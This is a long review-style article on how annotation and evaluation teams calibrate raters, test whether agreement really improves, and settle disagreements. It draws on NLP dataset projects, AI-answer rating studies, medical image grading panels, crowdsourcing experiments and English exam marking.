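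Before the organisation freezes the guidelines, raters should score items that nobody has discussed. Boudoua and colleagues have the same experts do the second round, but those experts may agree because they remember what they settled at the meeting, even if the guidelines don't explain it. The guidelines are also supposed to work for people who aren't experts. A better test would include a rater who missed the meeting and has only the guidelines.

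### How one disagreement becomes a rule

Suppose the draft guidelines ask raters to score concision from 1 to 4 and define a concise answer as one that "contains nothing unnecessary". A user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. The AI gives the right number of days, warns that rice has to go into the fridge soon after cooking, and adds a paragraph on why basmati is less sticky than other rice.

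One rater gives this a 4, because some cooks would like to know about basmati. Another gives it a 2, because the user asked for a number and also got two other things. Both raters noticed the same material but disagreed about what "unnecessary" means. The team writes a rule that material is necessary if the answer would be wrong, unsafe or unusable without it, and that each paragraph of unnecessary material lowers the score by one point. The team adds the rice answer to the guidelines as an example, with a score of 3. The warning is necessary because badly stored rice can make people ill, but the paragraph about basmati lowers the score by one point.

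The raters next score 20 new answers, since everyone now knows the rice answer is a 3 and scoring it again would prove nothing. One new answer converts an oven temperature and then adds a paragraph on the history of the Fahrenheit scale, and every rater gives it a 3. Another has no unnecessary paragraphs, but each paragraph opens by complimenting the user on the question. Half the raters give it a 4 because the rule mentions only paragraphs, and half give it a 3 because the compliments add up. The team changes "each paragraph" to "each paragraph's worth, added up across the answer", and has to test that wording on more new answers.

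The raters now agree more because the team has decided what concision means. Users who enjoy reading about basmati might have decided differently.

### Revising until agreement reaches 90%

The OntoNotes project, in which linguists labelled a large collection of texts for meaning, applied this procedure one word at a time. The linguists started from WordNet, a database that lists 22 senses of the verb "drive", but people couldn't reliably tell such fine senses apart. *OntoNotes* (Hovy, Marcus and colleagues, 2006) describes how a linguist merged a word's senses into broader groups, which two people then used to label 50 sentences. If they agreed on less than 90%, the linguist revised and clarified the groups. Only words that reached 90% agreement went on to full annotation.

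The sense groups kept changing. In 2006, driving a nail belonged with driving someone mad, under "force to a position or stance". By the final release, documented in *OntoNotes Release 5.0* (Weischedel, Pradhan and colleagues, 2012), it had moved to "excavate horizontally, as in mining", along with driving a tunnel through a mountain. The new category is an odd fit, but raters can agree on an odd category as long as they know what goes in it.

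Merging senses made the labelling at least three times as productive. It also helped software choose the right sense. A program trained on the grouped verbs was right 86.3% of the time, 10% better than earlier results on the ungrouped verbs. But the labels are less detailed, and no longer distinguish driving a taxi from driving to school. Some of the rise in agreement is also automatic, because two people who chose different senses will agree once those senses are merged.

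A pass on 50 sentences is limited evidence of agreement, because two people can pass by chance. If they would agree on 85% of all sentences containing a certain word, they have a 22% chance of agreeing on at least 45 of a random 50. If each retest uses new sentences, they have a 52% chance of passing at least one of three tests, even if the linguist's revisions don't improve agreement. After a pass, the word enters the project with a recorded agreement of 90% or more.

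Hovy and colleagues also report 91.8% agreement on labels that link expressions referring to the same thing, but they compared each person's labels with the adjudicated answer rather than with the other person's, which is an easier test. If two people agree 84% of the time and the adjudicator always picks one of their two answers, they will match the final answer 92% of the time on average.

An adjudicator who looks only at disagreements will also miss any mistake that both people made. In *OntoNotes*, a later paper about the same collection, Yu, Wu and Hovy (2008) looked for such mistakes by using software that guesses a word's sense from its context to pick out suspicious labels.

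### Four calibration rounds from 2026

*SciEval* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest improvement. Two science education researchers scored 29 school science lessons on 13 criteria. Official reports had already scored the longer units that contained the lessons, and the researchers had to work out which scores and evidence applied to each lesson. On the first attempt they agreed on 60.6% of the scores, with a kappa of 0.227. In two meetings led by a senior researcher, they then agreed on decision rules and corrected their first answers. When they independently rescored the same 29 lessons, agreement was 89.7% and kappa was 0.724.

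It would have been surprising if agreement hadn't risen on lessons they had just discussed and corrected. The better evidence came later, when the two researchers both scored 24 of the 221 lessons in the full annotation. They agreed on 95% of those scores, with a kappa of 0.858. If they had only been remembering the discussion, agreement should have fallen on other lessons. The rules therefore seem to have worked, unless the 24 lessons were easier. (Difficulty did vary. In the first round, kappa was 0.327 for the high school unit but only 0.131 for the middle school one.)

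The task may explain the large gain. In the finished dataset, 41.8% of the scores are "not applicable", so one clear rule about when a lesson contains enough evidence to score could have settled many disagreements at once. A single rule is unlikely to settle as many disagreements about overall quality.

In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026) measured how closely seven graduate trainees in clinical psychology matched gold answers from three experts. The trainees scored AI replies to people seeking counselling, judging, for example, how directive each reply was and whether its empathy was accurate. The experts had already fixed the scoring rules, so the workshop between the two rounds taught those rules instead of writing new ones. The second round used different conversations.

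| Reviewer | Match with gold, first round | Match with gold, second round | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| R6 | 68.3% | 76.1% | +7.8 |
| R7 | 69.9% | 69.0% | −0.9 |
| R5 | 70.8% | 78.6% | +7.8 |
| R3 | 72.7% | 78.7% | +6.0 |
| R4 | 75.6% | 76.4% | +0.8 |
| R2 | 76.6% | 80.2% | +3.6 |
| R1 | 81.2% | 82.8% | +1.6 |

The team dropped R7, who had the lowest overall score and was the only rater whose score fell. For six of the 20 attributes, it counted certain neighbouring scores as a match, which somewhat inflates the percentages.

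Im's study of customer-service agents had the strictest stopping rule of the four. Im decided in advance to hold one meeting, about policy compliance, and repeat the scoring once, whatever the result. After the two raters agreed to judge only the final outcome, they disagreed about 31 of the 120 conversations, down from 42. Raw agreement rose by 9 points, but kappa didn't rise because chance agreement rose as well. Chance agreement rose by about as much in SciEval, but raw agreement there rose by 29 points, so kappa rose too.

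The 31 remaining disagreements went to adjudication, along with 49 about the other two criteria. Adjudication produced another rule, that the agent must carry out a request the customer has fully confirmed, even if the customer then ends the conversation. The raters applied this rule to all seven conversations it affected, and Im kept the original labels alongside the final ones. But Im was also one of the two raters, and the other was a colleague, so outsiders given only the written rules might not have agreed as often.

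In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026) had three contractors score recordings of a customer-support voice agent. All three first scored the same five recordings on eight criteria, then met with a moderator to agree on how to read the rubric. The team kept informal notes on interpretation but didn't change the rubric's wording, and moved on to the main batch of 209 recordings without a second test. On that batch, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from −0.15 to 0.08 across the eight criteria, which means almost no agreement beyond chance.

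Sayyad and colleagues blame this on scores bunching near the top of the scale, which can depress alpha in the way that lopsided answers depress kappa. That can't be the whole explanation. They cite a figure of 90.9% for speech clarity as evidence that the raters agreed, but this is how often an AI judge's score was within a point of the raters' average. The three raters' own scores were all within a point of each other on only 50.7% of recordings. One rater averaged 3.74 for speech clarity and another 4.85, so a large difference in severity remained after the meeting.

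The team concluded that two of the criteria needed rewriting. One was how well the agent adapts its speaking rate. A 5 meant the agent matched the caller's pace perfectly, and a 3 meant it kept to a fixed but acceptable pace. Raters could also give a 4, but had to decide for themselves what it meant. A second test on a few new recordings would probably have exposed the problem before the contractors scored 209 recordings.

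### What else could have raised the scores

None of the four studies had a comparison group, and their designs differ in other ways that affect what each result can show:

| Study | Rules after the meeting | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | New decision rules | The same 29 lessons, then 24 lessons during full annotation |
| Badawi and colleagues | Unchanged | Different conversations |
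| Im | One new rule | The same 120 conversations |
| Sayyad and colleagues | Rubric unchanged, informal notes | None |

Practice could account for some of the improvement. Badawi's reviewers had each made nearly 400 judgements before the workshop, and people often get better at a task by doing it. The results would look the same whether the improvement came from practice or better rules. When a study reuses items, raters may also remember their earlier decisions.

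New items prevent that but may be easier or harder than the old ones. The 400 judgements in each of Badawi's rounds came from only about five client messages, with five AI replies to each, so one or two easy messages could have raised everybody's score.

Removing weak raters raises the average even if nobody improves. All seven of Badawi's reviewers averaged 73.6% in the first round and 77.4% in the second. Without R7, the second figure is 78.8%. Dropping R7 may well have been sensible, but the extra 1.4 points don't show that the workshop taught anybody anything. (R7's fall of 0.9 points is also small enough to be chance.)

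Regression to the mean could explain some of the improvement. Part of an unusually low score is bad luck, which probably won't recur, so the lowest scorers tend to improve even without training. The largest gains in the table went to reviewers who started low, which fits regression to the mean but also fits real learning, because those reviewers had the most to learn.

A rough calculation suggests that luck isn't the main explanation for R6's larger gain. If the judgements were independent, chance would account for about a quarter of the variation among the seven first-round scores. R6 started 5.3 points below the average, so we would expect that gap to shrink by about 1.3 points through chance alone, but R6 gained 4 points more than the average reviewer. Judgements of the same conversation aren't independent, so luck probably had a larger effect than this estimate.

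Boudoua and colleagues advise running more rounds if agreement is still too low after two, and OntoNotes kept revising until a word passed. This is a sensible way to improve guidelines, but it makes the final score a biased estimate of how well raters will agree later, because a team that stops at the first good result will sometimes stop on a lucky one.

### Separating the causes

A team can control for differences in difficulty by preparing two sets of items. Half the raters rate set A before the meeting and set B afterwards, and the other half do the reverse. If set B is easier, it raises the "before" scores of one half and the "after" scores of the other, so the effect cancels out.

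To avoid stopping on a lucky result, the team can limit the number of rounds in advance, as Im did. It can also set aside a final batch that raters score only once, and report the agreement on that batch whatever the result. SciEval's 24 lessons are close to such a batch. The team should report results for everyone who took part, including raters it later dismissed.

Agreement can rise after a calibration round because of practice or regression to the mean, so measuring the effect of calibration requires a comparison group. Suppose calibrated raters go from 60% agreement to 80%, and similar raters who score the same items but have no meeting go from 60% to 68%. Calibration then accounts for 12 of the 20 points. A third group could receive the revised guidelines but no meeting, which would show how much of the improvement comes from the document. This would be useful to a company with thousands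 of raters, because sending everyone a document is much easier than holding hundreds of meetings.

The groups would have to be fairly large. Two groups of three raters could easily differ by chance, and many projects don't have six raters. A small project could still compare criteria. Im's raters scored conversations on three criteria but discussed and rescored only one. If they had rescored all three, any improvement on the other two would have given a rough estimate of how much rescoring helps without discussion. This would have taken more of the raters' time but no extra raters.

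This stage takes less time and money than the main phase of scoring. Badawi and colleagues spent 15 hours and $1,500 introducing reviewers to the task and running the workshops, compared with 163 hours and $6,528 on the main phase. Experts spent another 40 hours writing the manual and calibrating. If the team finds a flaw after the main phase, it may have to pay for much of that phase again.

### How often researchers report any of this

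Klie and colleagues examined 591 publications that introduced text datasets, of which 314 reported human annotation or validation. They rated quality management as good or excellent in most of them and subpar in 30%. Yet the publications rarely mentioned training, pilot studies or repeated rounds of annotation. Most settled disagreements by majority vote, and only three datasets used a statistical method of combining labels, such as Dawid and Skene's. Researchers often measured agreement on too few items to support a firm conclusion, and often didn't interpret the result. Klie and colleagues note that few studies have thoroughly tested how these methods affect quality, speed or agreement. Their list of good practices therefore rests mainly on textbooks and common use.

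Studies in which people evaluate AI writing report even less. *LongEval* (2023) found 44 papers with human evaluations of long summaries. Only 12 gave a figure for agreement between raters, and nine included the raters' instructions or a picture of the interface.

Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) did a much larger survey in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*. They read 284 papers on long AI-generated text, published at computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025, and checked each for 20 details that another team would need to repeat the human evaluation. More than half the papers reported seven or fewer.

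| Detail | Share of papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| What the raters judged | 98% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Guidelines given to the raters | About 50% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| How disagreements became final ratings | About 30% |
| Any procedure to ensure quality, such as training or a pilot | 22% |

They gave credit for any mention, however brief, so the share of papers with an adequate description must be lower. None of the papers used a power analysis, the standard calculation of how many items a study needs to detect a difference. A larger share of papers reported agreement than in *LongEval*, but the two surveys covered different kinds of papers, so this doesn't prove that reporting habits have improved.

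Some papers report no agreement figure because they had only one rater, and *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey covering 2018 to 2025, puts them in the same "not reported" category as papers that could have reported one and didn't. Some researchers also calibrate their raters carefully but leave this out of the paper to save space. The 22% is therefore the share of papers that described a quality procedure, and the share that used one could be higher.

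Mei and colleagues calibrated their own raters much as the guides recommend. They revised the survey questions over four rounds, using five papers in each. Three newly recruited raters then answered the questions for ten papers, discussed their mistakes one-on-one with the lead authors, and took a final test on five more papers. In describing their methods, they report 81% agreement on the yes/no questions in that test, with a kappa of 0.51. But in a later sample paragraph showing other researchers how to report such a study, they give 73% agreement and a kappa of 0.54 for the same test.

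## Studies of how disagreements are settled

Calibrated raters still disagree about some items, and an item's final rating can depend on the method of adjudication.

### One article, five methods

Suppose three raters score an article about back pain from 1 to 5. The article is clear and practical, but one sentence recommends two weeks in bed, even though most people recover faster if they keep moving. The guidelines cap an article's score at 2 if it makes a false medical claim. One rater notices the sentence and gives the article a 2. The others miss it and give a 4 and a 5.

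| Method | What might happen | Final rating |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | No two raters agree, so the organisation takes the middle score | 4 |
| Extra rater | A fourth rater also misses the sentence and gives a 4, which now has two votes | 4 |
| Senior adjudicator | A supervisor notices the sentence but thinks it is too minor for the cap | 3 |
| Expert panel | Three physiotherapists rate the article afresh and all recognise the bad advice | 2 |
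| Discussion among the original raters | The first rater quotes the sentence, and the others check it and change their scores | 2 |

The vote takes no extra work, but it lets two people who missed something outvote the one who saw it. Taking the average instead of the middle score would give the article 3.7. With an extra rater, the score depends on whether that person reads the sentence. The discussion could have ended at 4 if the first rater had been new and had given way to two confident colleagues.

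### Votes and panels in medicine

Doctors who grade medical images have compared several of these methods. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, had three retina specialists grade photographs of the back of the eye for damage caused by diabetes, using a five-level scale. The specialists graded alone, then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on until they reached consensus.

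The consensus grade differed from the specialists' majority vote on 113 of 1,813 usable photographs. It was more severe on 97 and milder on 16. The consensus grade was moderate or worse for 210 photographs, and the majority vote had been below moderate for 25 of them.

These figures measure how often discussion changed the result, not how accurate the result was. The same three people produced the votes and the consensus, and no separate test established how damaged each eye was. Still, many of the changes were probably real corrections. A specialist examined 193 cases in which the majority of three other eye doctors had differed from the consensus. In 69 of them, the doctors had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels that look like red dots and that a trained person can check once somebody points them out.

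A panel that discusses each case until its members agree will always end in agreement, so a better test of consistency is whether a second panel would reach the same answers. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, gave 1,100 chest X-rays to two separate panels of three radiologists. The members of each panel first rated the X-rays alone, then discussed their disagreements online for up to two rounds. A majority vote settled any that remained. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between single readers from the two panels, then between the panels' combined answers. In the "any reader" column, a panel reported a finding if at least one member had seen it.

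| Finding | Single readers | Majority vote | Any reader | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Voting improved on single readers for every finding, but discussion was clearly better than voting for only two. Fractures are easy to miss but easy to confirm, so the rest of the panel usually accepted a fracture once a colleague pointed it out. The "any reader" rule did just as well without discussion. An organisation could treat the back-pain article the same way and apply the cap whenever one rater quotes a false claim and someone confirms that it is false.

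Disputes about fluid in the lungs were mostly about how much fluid was enough to count. Discussion helped with these disputes, though the two panels still often disagreed. Both panels discussed one possible collapsed lung and reached opposite conclusions. They had no CT scans to settle it, so this study measured only agreement.

A senior adjudicator can be about as consistent as a vote. Domalpally, Trane and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale*, compared three methods on photographs of 129 eyes: a single reader, a majority vote, and two readers with a senior reader to settle disputes. They ran each method twice with different people. All three methods had a weighted kappa above 0.8, and the vote had the highest. But the vote left 11% of the eyes without a usable grade, compared with 1.5% for the other two methods, possibly because three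 readers choosing among 12 steps can easily pick three different ones. This study also had no outside standard, so a senior reader with a consistent bias would have scored as well as an unbiased one.

### Which disagreements discussion can settle

In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) recruited 316 Mechanical Turk workers for two tasks. One was to decide whether a product review was sarcastic, and the other was to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place. After classifying ten texts alone, workers joined groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. They discussed the disputed text in two rounds of online chat, and each then privately chose a final answer, which could be "irresolvable".

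The researchers had correct answers for 25 of the sentences about people and places, based on published labelling rules. Workers were significantly more accurate on these after discussion. In two small comparison groups, 24 people reconsidered their answers without learning what anyone else thought, and 26 found out who had disagreed with them but couldn't discuss it. Neither group improved significantly, so workers seem to have benefited from hearing reasons rather than from a second look or from learning that they were outnumbered. However, the accuracy scores left out "irresolvable" answers, so discussion could have raised the scores partly by leading unsure people to withdraw wrong answers.

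Groups often failed to agree when they blamed the dispute on a vague definition, contradictory evidence in the text or personal taste. When everyone in a group blamed a vague definition, the odds of agreement were about a quarter of the odds when nobody did. But workers gave these explanations after the discussion, and some may have called a case a matter of taste because they had failed to settle it. Groups that thought a case needed more expertise were less likely to settle it correctly, which is a reason to send such cases to an expert instead of discussing them further.

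Disputes about sarcasm were no harder to settle than disputes about people and places, even though sarcasm is more subjective. Consensus evidently doesn't prove that a question has a single right answer.

### Is it enough to monitor agreement?

In *On the Relation Between Assessor's Agreement and Accuracy in Gamified Relevance Assessment* (2015), Megorskaya, Kukushkin and Serdyukov of the Russian search company Yandex tested whether monitoring agreement between raters could replace most of an employer's gold questions. They had 98 people rate printed web pages on a six-point relevance scale in six versions of a game. They judged accuracy against ratings by volunteers who knew the subjects, which included chess, hiking and table tennis.

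In the basic game, two people rated each page alone and then tried to agree on a rating. If they couldn't, they called a referee, who was the available player with the best record of matching partners so far. Players could win by matching either their partners or the experts most often.

| Version of the game | First ratings that matched | First ratings that were correct | Final ratings that were correct | Pages sent to a referee |
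|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 48% | 44% | 54% | 21% |
| Rewarded only for matching, with two instigators | 53% | 45% | 49% | 6% |
| No discussion | 39% | 42% | 42% | None |
| Experienced raters | 62% | 52% | 54% | 15% |
| Three raters per page | 46% | 45% | 53% | 3% |
| Experienced moderators as referees | 42% | 42% | 52% | 36% |

Discussion raised accuracy by about 10 points in the basic game. Since the two players had already agreed on 48% of the pages, the whole gain came from the other 52%, where accuracy must have risen by about 20 points. Experienced raters gained much less, perhaps because they had less to learn from each other.

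The table also shows that raters can agree more often without being much more accurate. Players who had discussed earlier pages matched each other on 48% of their first ratings of later pages, compared with 39% for players who were not allowed to talk. The accuracy of those first ratings was 44% for players who had talked and 42% for those who had not. The players who talked may have learned each other's habits rather than what made a page relevant.

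In the second version, the researchers told players that only matching counted. They also planted two instigators, who hinted that everyone should give every page the same rating. Players matched slightly more often than in the basic game and rarely used a referee. Discussion no longer improved accuracy significantly. Some players later admitted trying to guess what their partner would say.

Megorskaya and colleagues conclude that agreement can be the main measure of quality, as long as raters know that someone is also checking their accuracy. They recommend three to five raters per page, partly because individual players' agreement and accuracy correlated most strongly in the three-rater game (0.72, compared with 0.42 in the basic game). However, each game had only 16 to 18 people, so that difference could easily be due to chance. The case for keeping some gold questions is stronger than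 the case for cutting them back, because the instigators show how a badly chosen target can encourage raters to make the same mistakes, which agreement can't reveal.

### Written reasons and second passes

Raters can also exchange reasons without meeting. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, asked people on Mechanical Turk to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search topic. Some gave only a rating, while others also had to copy two or three sentences from the page to support it. In a two-stage version, reviewers saw one rater's judgement and excerpt, then confirmed or changed the rating. For each version, the team collected five judgements per page on 700 pages and compared them with expert ratings from TREC, a US government programme for testing search technology.

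| | Rating only | Rating with excerpt | Two-stage review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one rating (after one review in the two-stage version) | 65% | 80% | 85% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote | 84% | 92% | 96% |
| Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement for several raters | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

Having to copy an excerpt as evidence made ratings more accurate, even though nobody used the excerpts to choose the final answer. The requirement probably makes raters read more carefully, and makes a random answer almost as much work as an honest one. Raters who had done at least 20 tasks took an average of 29 seconds with an excerpt and 27 without. But raters who disliked looking for excerpts could leave for other work, so the excerpt version may have kept more of the careful ones.

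One rater and one reviewer together were about as accurate (85%) as a vote of five people who gave no reasons (84%), and would need three fewer ratings per page. The rise in accuracy against the expert ratings is better evidence that reviewing helped than the agreement among reviewers is, because all the reviewers of a page saw the same first judgement and could agree by leaving it unchanged.

In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (July 2026), Tao, Friedland and colleagues at Amazon had people answer questions, then answer them again after seeing an earlier answer, either their own or another person's, with a short explanation of it. The researchers told them they didn't have to agree with the earlier answer.

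Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose on all three tasks. It went from 0.819 to 0.892 when people guessed the score out of 10 that went with a film review, from 0.685 to 0.731 on a multiple-choice mathematics task, and from 0.529 to 0.560 on questions about the order of events. Some of this increase was bound to happen, since people who see the same earlier answer can all follow it.

But the average person's accuracy also rose, from 83% to 88% in mathematics and from 38% to 40% on the order of events. The typical error on film reviews fell from about 1.6 points to 1.4. The study can't show how much of the improvement came from reading someone's reasons, because it had no group that answered twice without seeing an earlier answer.

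### Seniority, conformity and lost votes

In a panel with mixed experience, junior members may defer to whoever has the most authority. Duggan and colleagues hid the radiologists' identities from each other for this reason, as Google did with raters in its old resolving stage. Schaekermann and colleagues gave workers random names such as "Joyful Joliot" so they could address each other without knowing who anyone was. None of these projects compared anonymous raters with named ones, so the case for anonymity is based more on common sense than on measured effects.

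*Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ali, Basham and colleagues, 2019) compared one panel of retina specialists, who met in person to settle their disagreements over a set of 499 photographs, with four other panels that did so online in their own time. The online panels' final grades closely matched the first panel's, with weighted kappas from 0.92 to 0.96. Meeting in person therefore doesn't seem to have distorted many grades, though easy photographs that nobody disputed would also raise the kappas.

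Seniority can also discourage raters from thinking for themselves. Yandex's players called for a referee on 36% of pages when the referees were experienced moderators and on 21% when they were fellow players, but the final ratings were no more accurate. Raters who must write down their reasons before calling a supervisor at least have to think about the case first. Supervisors are also easier to challenge if they must cite a rule, as with the one who thought two weeks in bed was too minor for the cap.

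Raters also face pressure to conform to their peers. The basic protection is to have everyone record a rating before seeing anyone else's. A private final vote also helps, and so does an option such as "irresolvable", which lets raters stop arguing without pretending to be convinced. Organisations should also avoid accidentally rewarding agreement. If disputed items mean extra unpaid work, raters can save time by guessing the popular answer. Schaekermann and colleagues prevented this by giving workers with few disputes ordinary items to fill the time. But they also offered a bonus when everyone in a group chose the correct answer, which rewarded unanimity as well as accuracy.

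The researchers tested for conformity by looking at groups that had started with two people against one. About half of these groups ended with the majority's original answer, which the researchers took as a sign that people weren't just following the majority. That is weak evidence, because the other half includes groups that never agreed, and there is no reason to expect an honest discussion to favour the majority exactly half the time. It would be more informative to count how often a lone worker with the correct answer gave it up, and how often one with the wrong answer kept it.

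A lone dissenter with good evidence can persuade the rest of a panel. In one of Duggan and colleagues' cases, most of the panel thought a patient's heart was a normal size until the third radiologist measured it against the width of the chest.

An organisation also loses information if it keeps only the final rating after adjudication. A 4 that began as 2, 4 and 5 then looks the same as a 4 everyone agreed on. The organisation can no longer calculate how well its raters agree on their own, estimate their error rates with a method like Dawid and Skene's, or find out whether the rater who gave the 2 was right. Storing every original rating, reason and revision costs almost nothing, and Schaekermann and colleagues published theirs. The original ratings matter even more for items with no single right answer.

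### Using the log and choosing what to adjudicate

A log of disputes is most useful for revising guidelines if it records why people disagreed. Of the 193 differences in the log for retinal photographs, 69 were missed microaneurysms, which require closer inspection or better practice images. Another 39 were about whether a mark was real or an artefact, such as dust on the lens, and the guidelines could show examples of these. In 30 more, people disagreed about whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a small bleed, and a sharper definition might help.

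Sometimes a single dispute reveals that raters are applying different versions of a rule. Some of Krause and colleagues' specialists had been referring patients for swelling at the centre of the retina if they saw certain deposits within two disc diameters of the centre, instead of the one in the protocol (the optic disc is where the nerve leaves the eye). After discussion revealed this, the panel reviewed every photograph the rule might affect, including those on which its members had agreed. An organisation that corrected only the disputed items would leave judgments based on the old rule in place everywhere else.

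Reading a log can also reveal that raters are arguing about the wrong thing. In Ali and colleagues' study, two of the online panels used a form that asked about individual features of the eye as well as its overall grade. They settled their disputes in fewer rounds than the two that discussed only the grade. Raters of AI answers could similarly record whether each factual claim is true before arguing over whether to give a 3 or a 4.

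Adjudicating every item is rarely worth the money. Suppose two raters answer 10,000 yes/no questions, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 1,800 items, and picking one of the two answers at random would get about 900 of those wrong. If an adjudicator charges $5 an item and is always right, settling the disagreements costs $9,000, or about $10 for each error avoided. The other 8,200 items contain only about 100 errors, because both raters have to be wrong. Checking all 8,200 would cost $41,000, or about $410 per error.

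The calculation changes if the raters have misread the same rule. If the misreading makes both wrong on 500 of the 10,000 items, the items they agree on will contain about 600 errors, none of which will reach the adjudicator. A random check of 200 agreed items would cost $1,000 and find about 14 errors, compared with two or three if the raters' errors were independent. Whoever does the check shouldn't see the existing ratings.

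Asking raters to predict which items others will dispute is less reliable. In a study by Schaekermann and colleagues, workers' predictions were 61% accurate for sentences about people and places, where guessing would give 50%, and no better than chance for sarcasm.

Adjudication is most valuable for items that an organisation will use individually, such as gold questions, or use to test an AI system. Krause and colleagues trained software to grade eye disease on 1.67 million photographs and adjudicated none of them. They saved their specialists' time for the photographs in the final test and for 3,737 others that they used to choose the software's settings. The software was considerably more accurate than an earlier version, and they attribute much of the improvement to the small adjudicated set. But they also used more training data, sharper images and a new design, so the contribution of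 adjudication is unclear.

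## Long-term records from examination marking

Examination boards have paid large groups of people to mark essays for decades, so their records cover far longer periods than most experiments on raters. They check the marks carefully because a student's university place may depend on them. Marking essays also resembles rating AI answers, since markers work from written criteria but must still weigh several merits at once.

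### How England keeps markers to one standard

Most students in England take exams called GCSEs at about 16, and many take A levels at 18. Four exam boards, regulated by Ofqual, run these exams. Ofqual (2025) reports that in summer 2025 more than 1.3 million students produced over 17 million scripts, and the boards filled about 73,000 examiner contracts. Most examiners are current or former teachers. According to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), they have on average taught for 20 years and marked exams for 10.

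Before marking starts, senior examiners choose some real answers and agree on a "definitive" mark for each. The boards then train the other examiners on the mark scheme, the guidelines for one exam paper. Each examiner has to mark a sample of answers to the required standard before being allowed to mark the exam. This stage is called standardisation.

Examiners do most of their marking on screen. The answers with definitive marks serve as hidden gold questions, which the boards call seeds, and typically make up about 5% of the work. Suppose a history essay has a definitive mark of 18 out of 25 and a tolerance of 2. An examiner who gives it 20 carries on, but one who gives it 22 is out of tolerance. The board may then offer guidance or retraining, or stop the examiner from marking until a supervisor is confident that they understand the mark scheme. It may also recheck their earlier marking.

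Exam boards check examiners each time they log on, and again at random times. Many boards also split each script by question and send the parts to different examiners, so a harsh examiner affects only part of a student's result.

For some long answers, two examiners mark the same response without seeing each other's marks. One version uses the senior examiner's mark. Another uses the higher of the two marks, unless they are too far apart. Using the higher mark is slightly lenient to students. If each mark has a random error of about 2 points, the higher of the two will be about 1 point too high on average.

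When examiners mark on paper, they send samples of their marking to a senior colleague. If an examiner is consistently too harsh or too generous, the board may adjust their marks. If an examiner is inconsistent, the board stops them from marking and reviews their work, because no single adjustment would correct the errors.

### How often markers match the definitive mark

Marks on seeds provide a record of how well examiners agree with their seniors. *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016) analysed 11.8 million of these marks. Agreement was much lower on questions worth more marks, presumably because long answers require more judgement. In physics, where most questions are short, examiners gave exactly the definitive mark 94.7% of the time in 2015 and were more than one mark away 0.6% of the time. Schools Week's *Half of English literature exam papers not given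 correct grade* contrasts the physics figure with about 50% in English.

Small marking errors add up over a whole exam. Rhead and colleagues simulated total marks for two physics papers, each worth 60 marks. On one, 48% of students would get exactly the definitive total and 95% would be within one mark of it. On the other, the figures were 21.5% and 59%.

They later repeated the analysis with 16.4 million marks from summer 2017. This time Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, in *Marking consistency metrics*, also estimated how often a student would get the grade that the definitive marks would produce. The averages for single papers, which follow from the thresholds they published, vary widely by subject:

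| Subject | Papers | Average chance of the definitive grade on one paper |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60 | 87.5% |
| Chemistry | 37 | 86.1% |
| Physics | 45 | 80.5% |
| Psychology | 15 | 64.0% |
| Geography | 31 | 60.2% |
| English language | 19 | 51.5% |
| English literature | 27 | 51.0% |
| History | 64 | 50.9% |
| English language and literature | 11 | 44.6% |

A full qualification combines several papers, so some marking errors cancel out. A candidate's chance of receiving the definitive grade for a whole qualification ranged from 52% in English language and literature to 96% in mathematics. For every qualification, the chance of receiving a grade within one grade of the definitive one was above 95%.

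These percentages depend on the design of the exam as well as the marking. A one-mark error changes a student's grade only if the student is close to a grade boundary, and more students are close to one when the boundaries are close together.

Some English literature essays deserve 17 or 18 equally, but the boards record only one definitive mark, and a defensible 17 counts as wrong if that mark is 18. So it doesn't follow that half of English literature papers get a bad mark, but a student's grade may still depend on who marked the essay.

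The figures also depend on which seeds the boards choose. Blank answers would make all examiners look accurate, and unusually difficult ones would make them look inaccurate. Examiners may remember a seed they have seen before. When most examiners give a seed a mark other than the definitive one, the definitive mark may be wrong.

Agreement has been stable. Physics examiners matched 94.7% of definitive marks in 2013, 93.9% in 2014 and 94.7% in 2015, and in seven subjects agreement on six-mark questions barely changed between 2013 and 2017. Ofqual said in reply to a parliamentary question that marking is generally good and comparable with that in other countries. That international standard is fairly easy to meet, because exact agreement in the foreign studies ranged from 46% to 75%. In *Exam marking consistency*, Sherwood complains that Ofqual has published the figures for whole qualifications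 only once, in 2018.

### Whether severity lasts

Eckes's *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments* found that the raters of a German language exam differed strongly in severity, though each was fairly consistent overall. This fits the idea that training makes each marker consistent without making them all equally strict. But the study had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show how much of the consistency came from training.

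England's totals also can't show whether any examiners were severe. In the 2015 physics data, marks that were too low were about as common as marks that were too high, which could mean that no examiner was severe or that severe and lenient examiners balanced each other.

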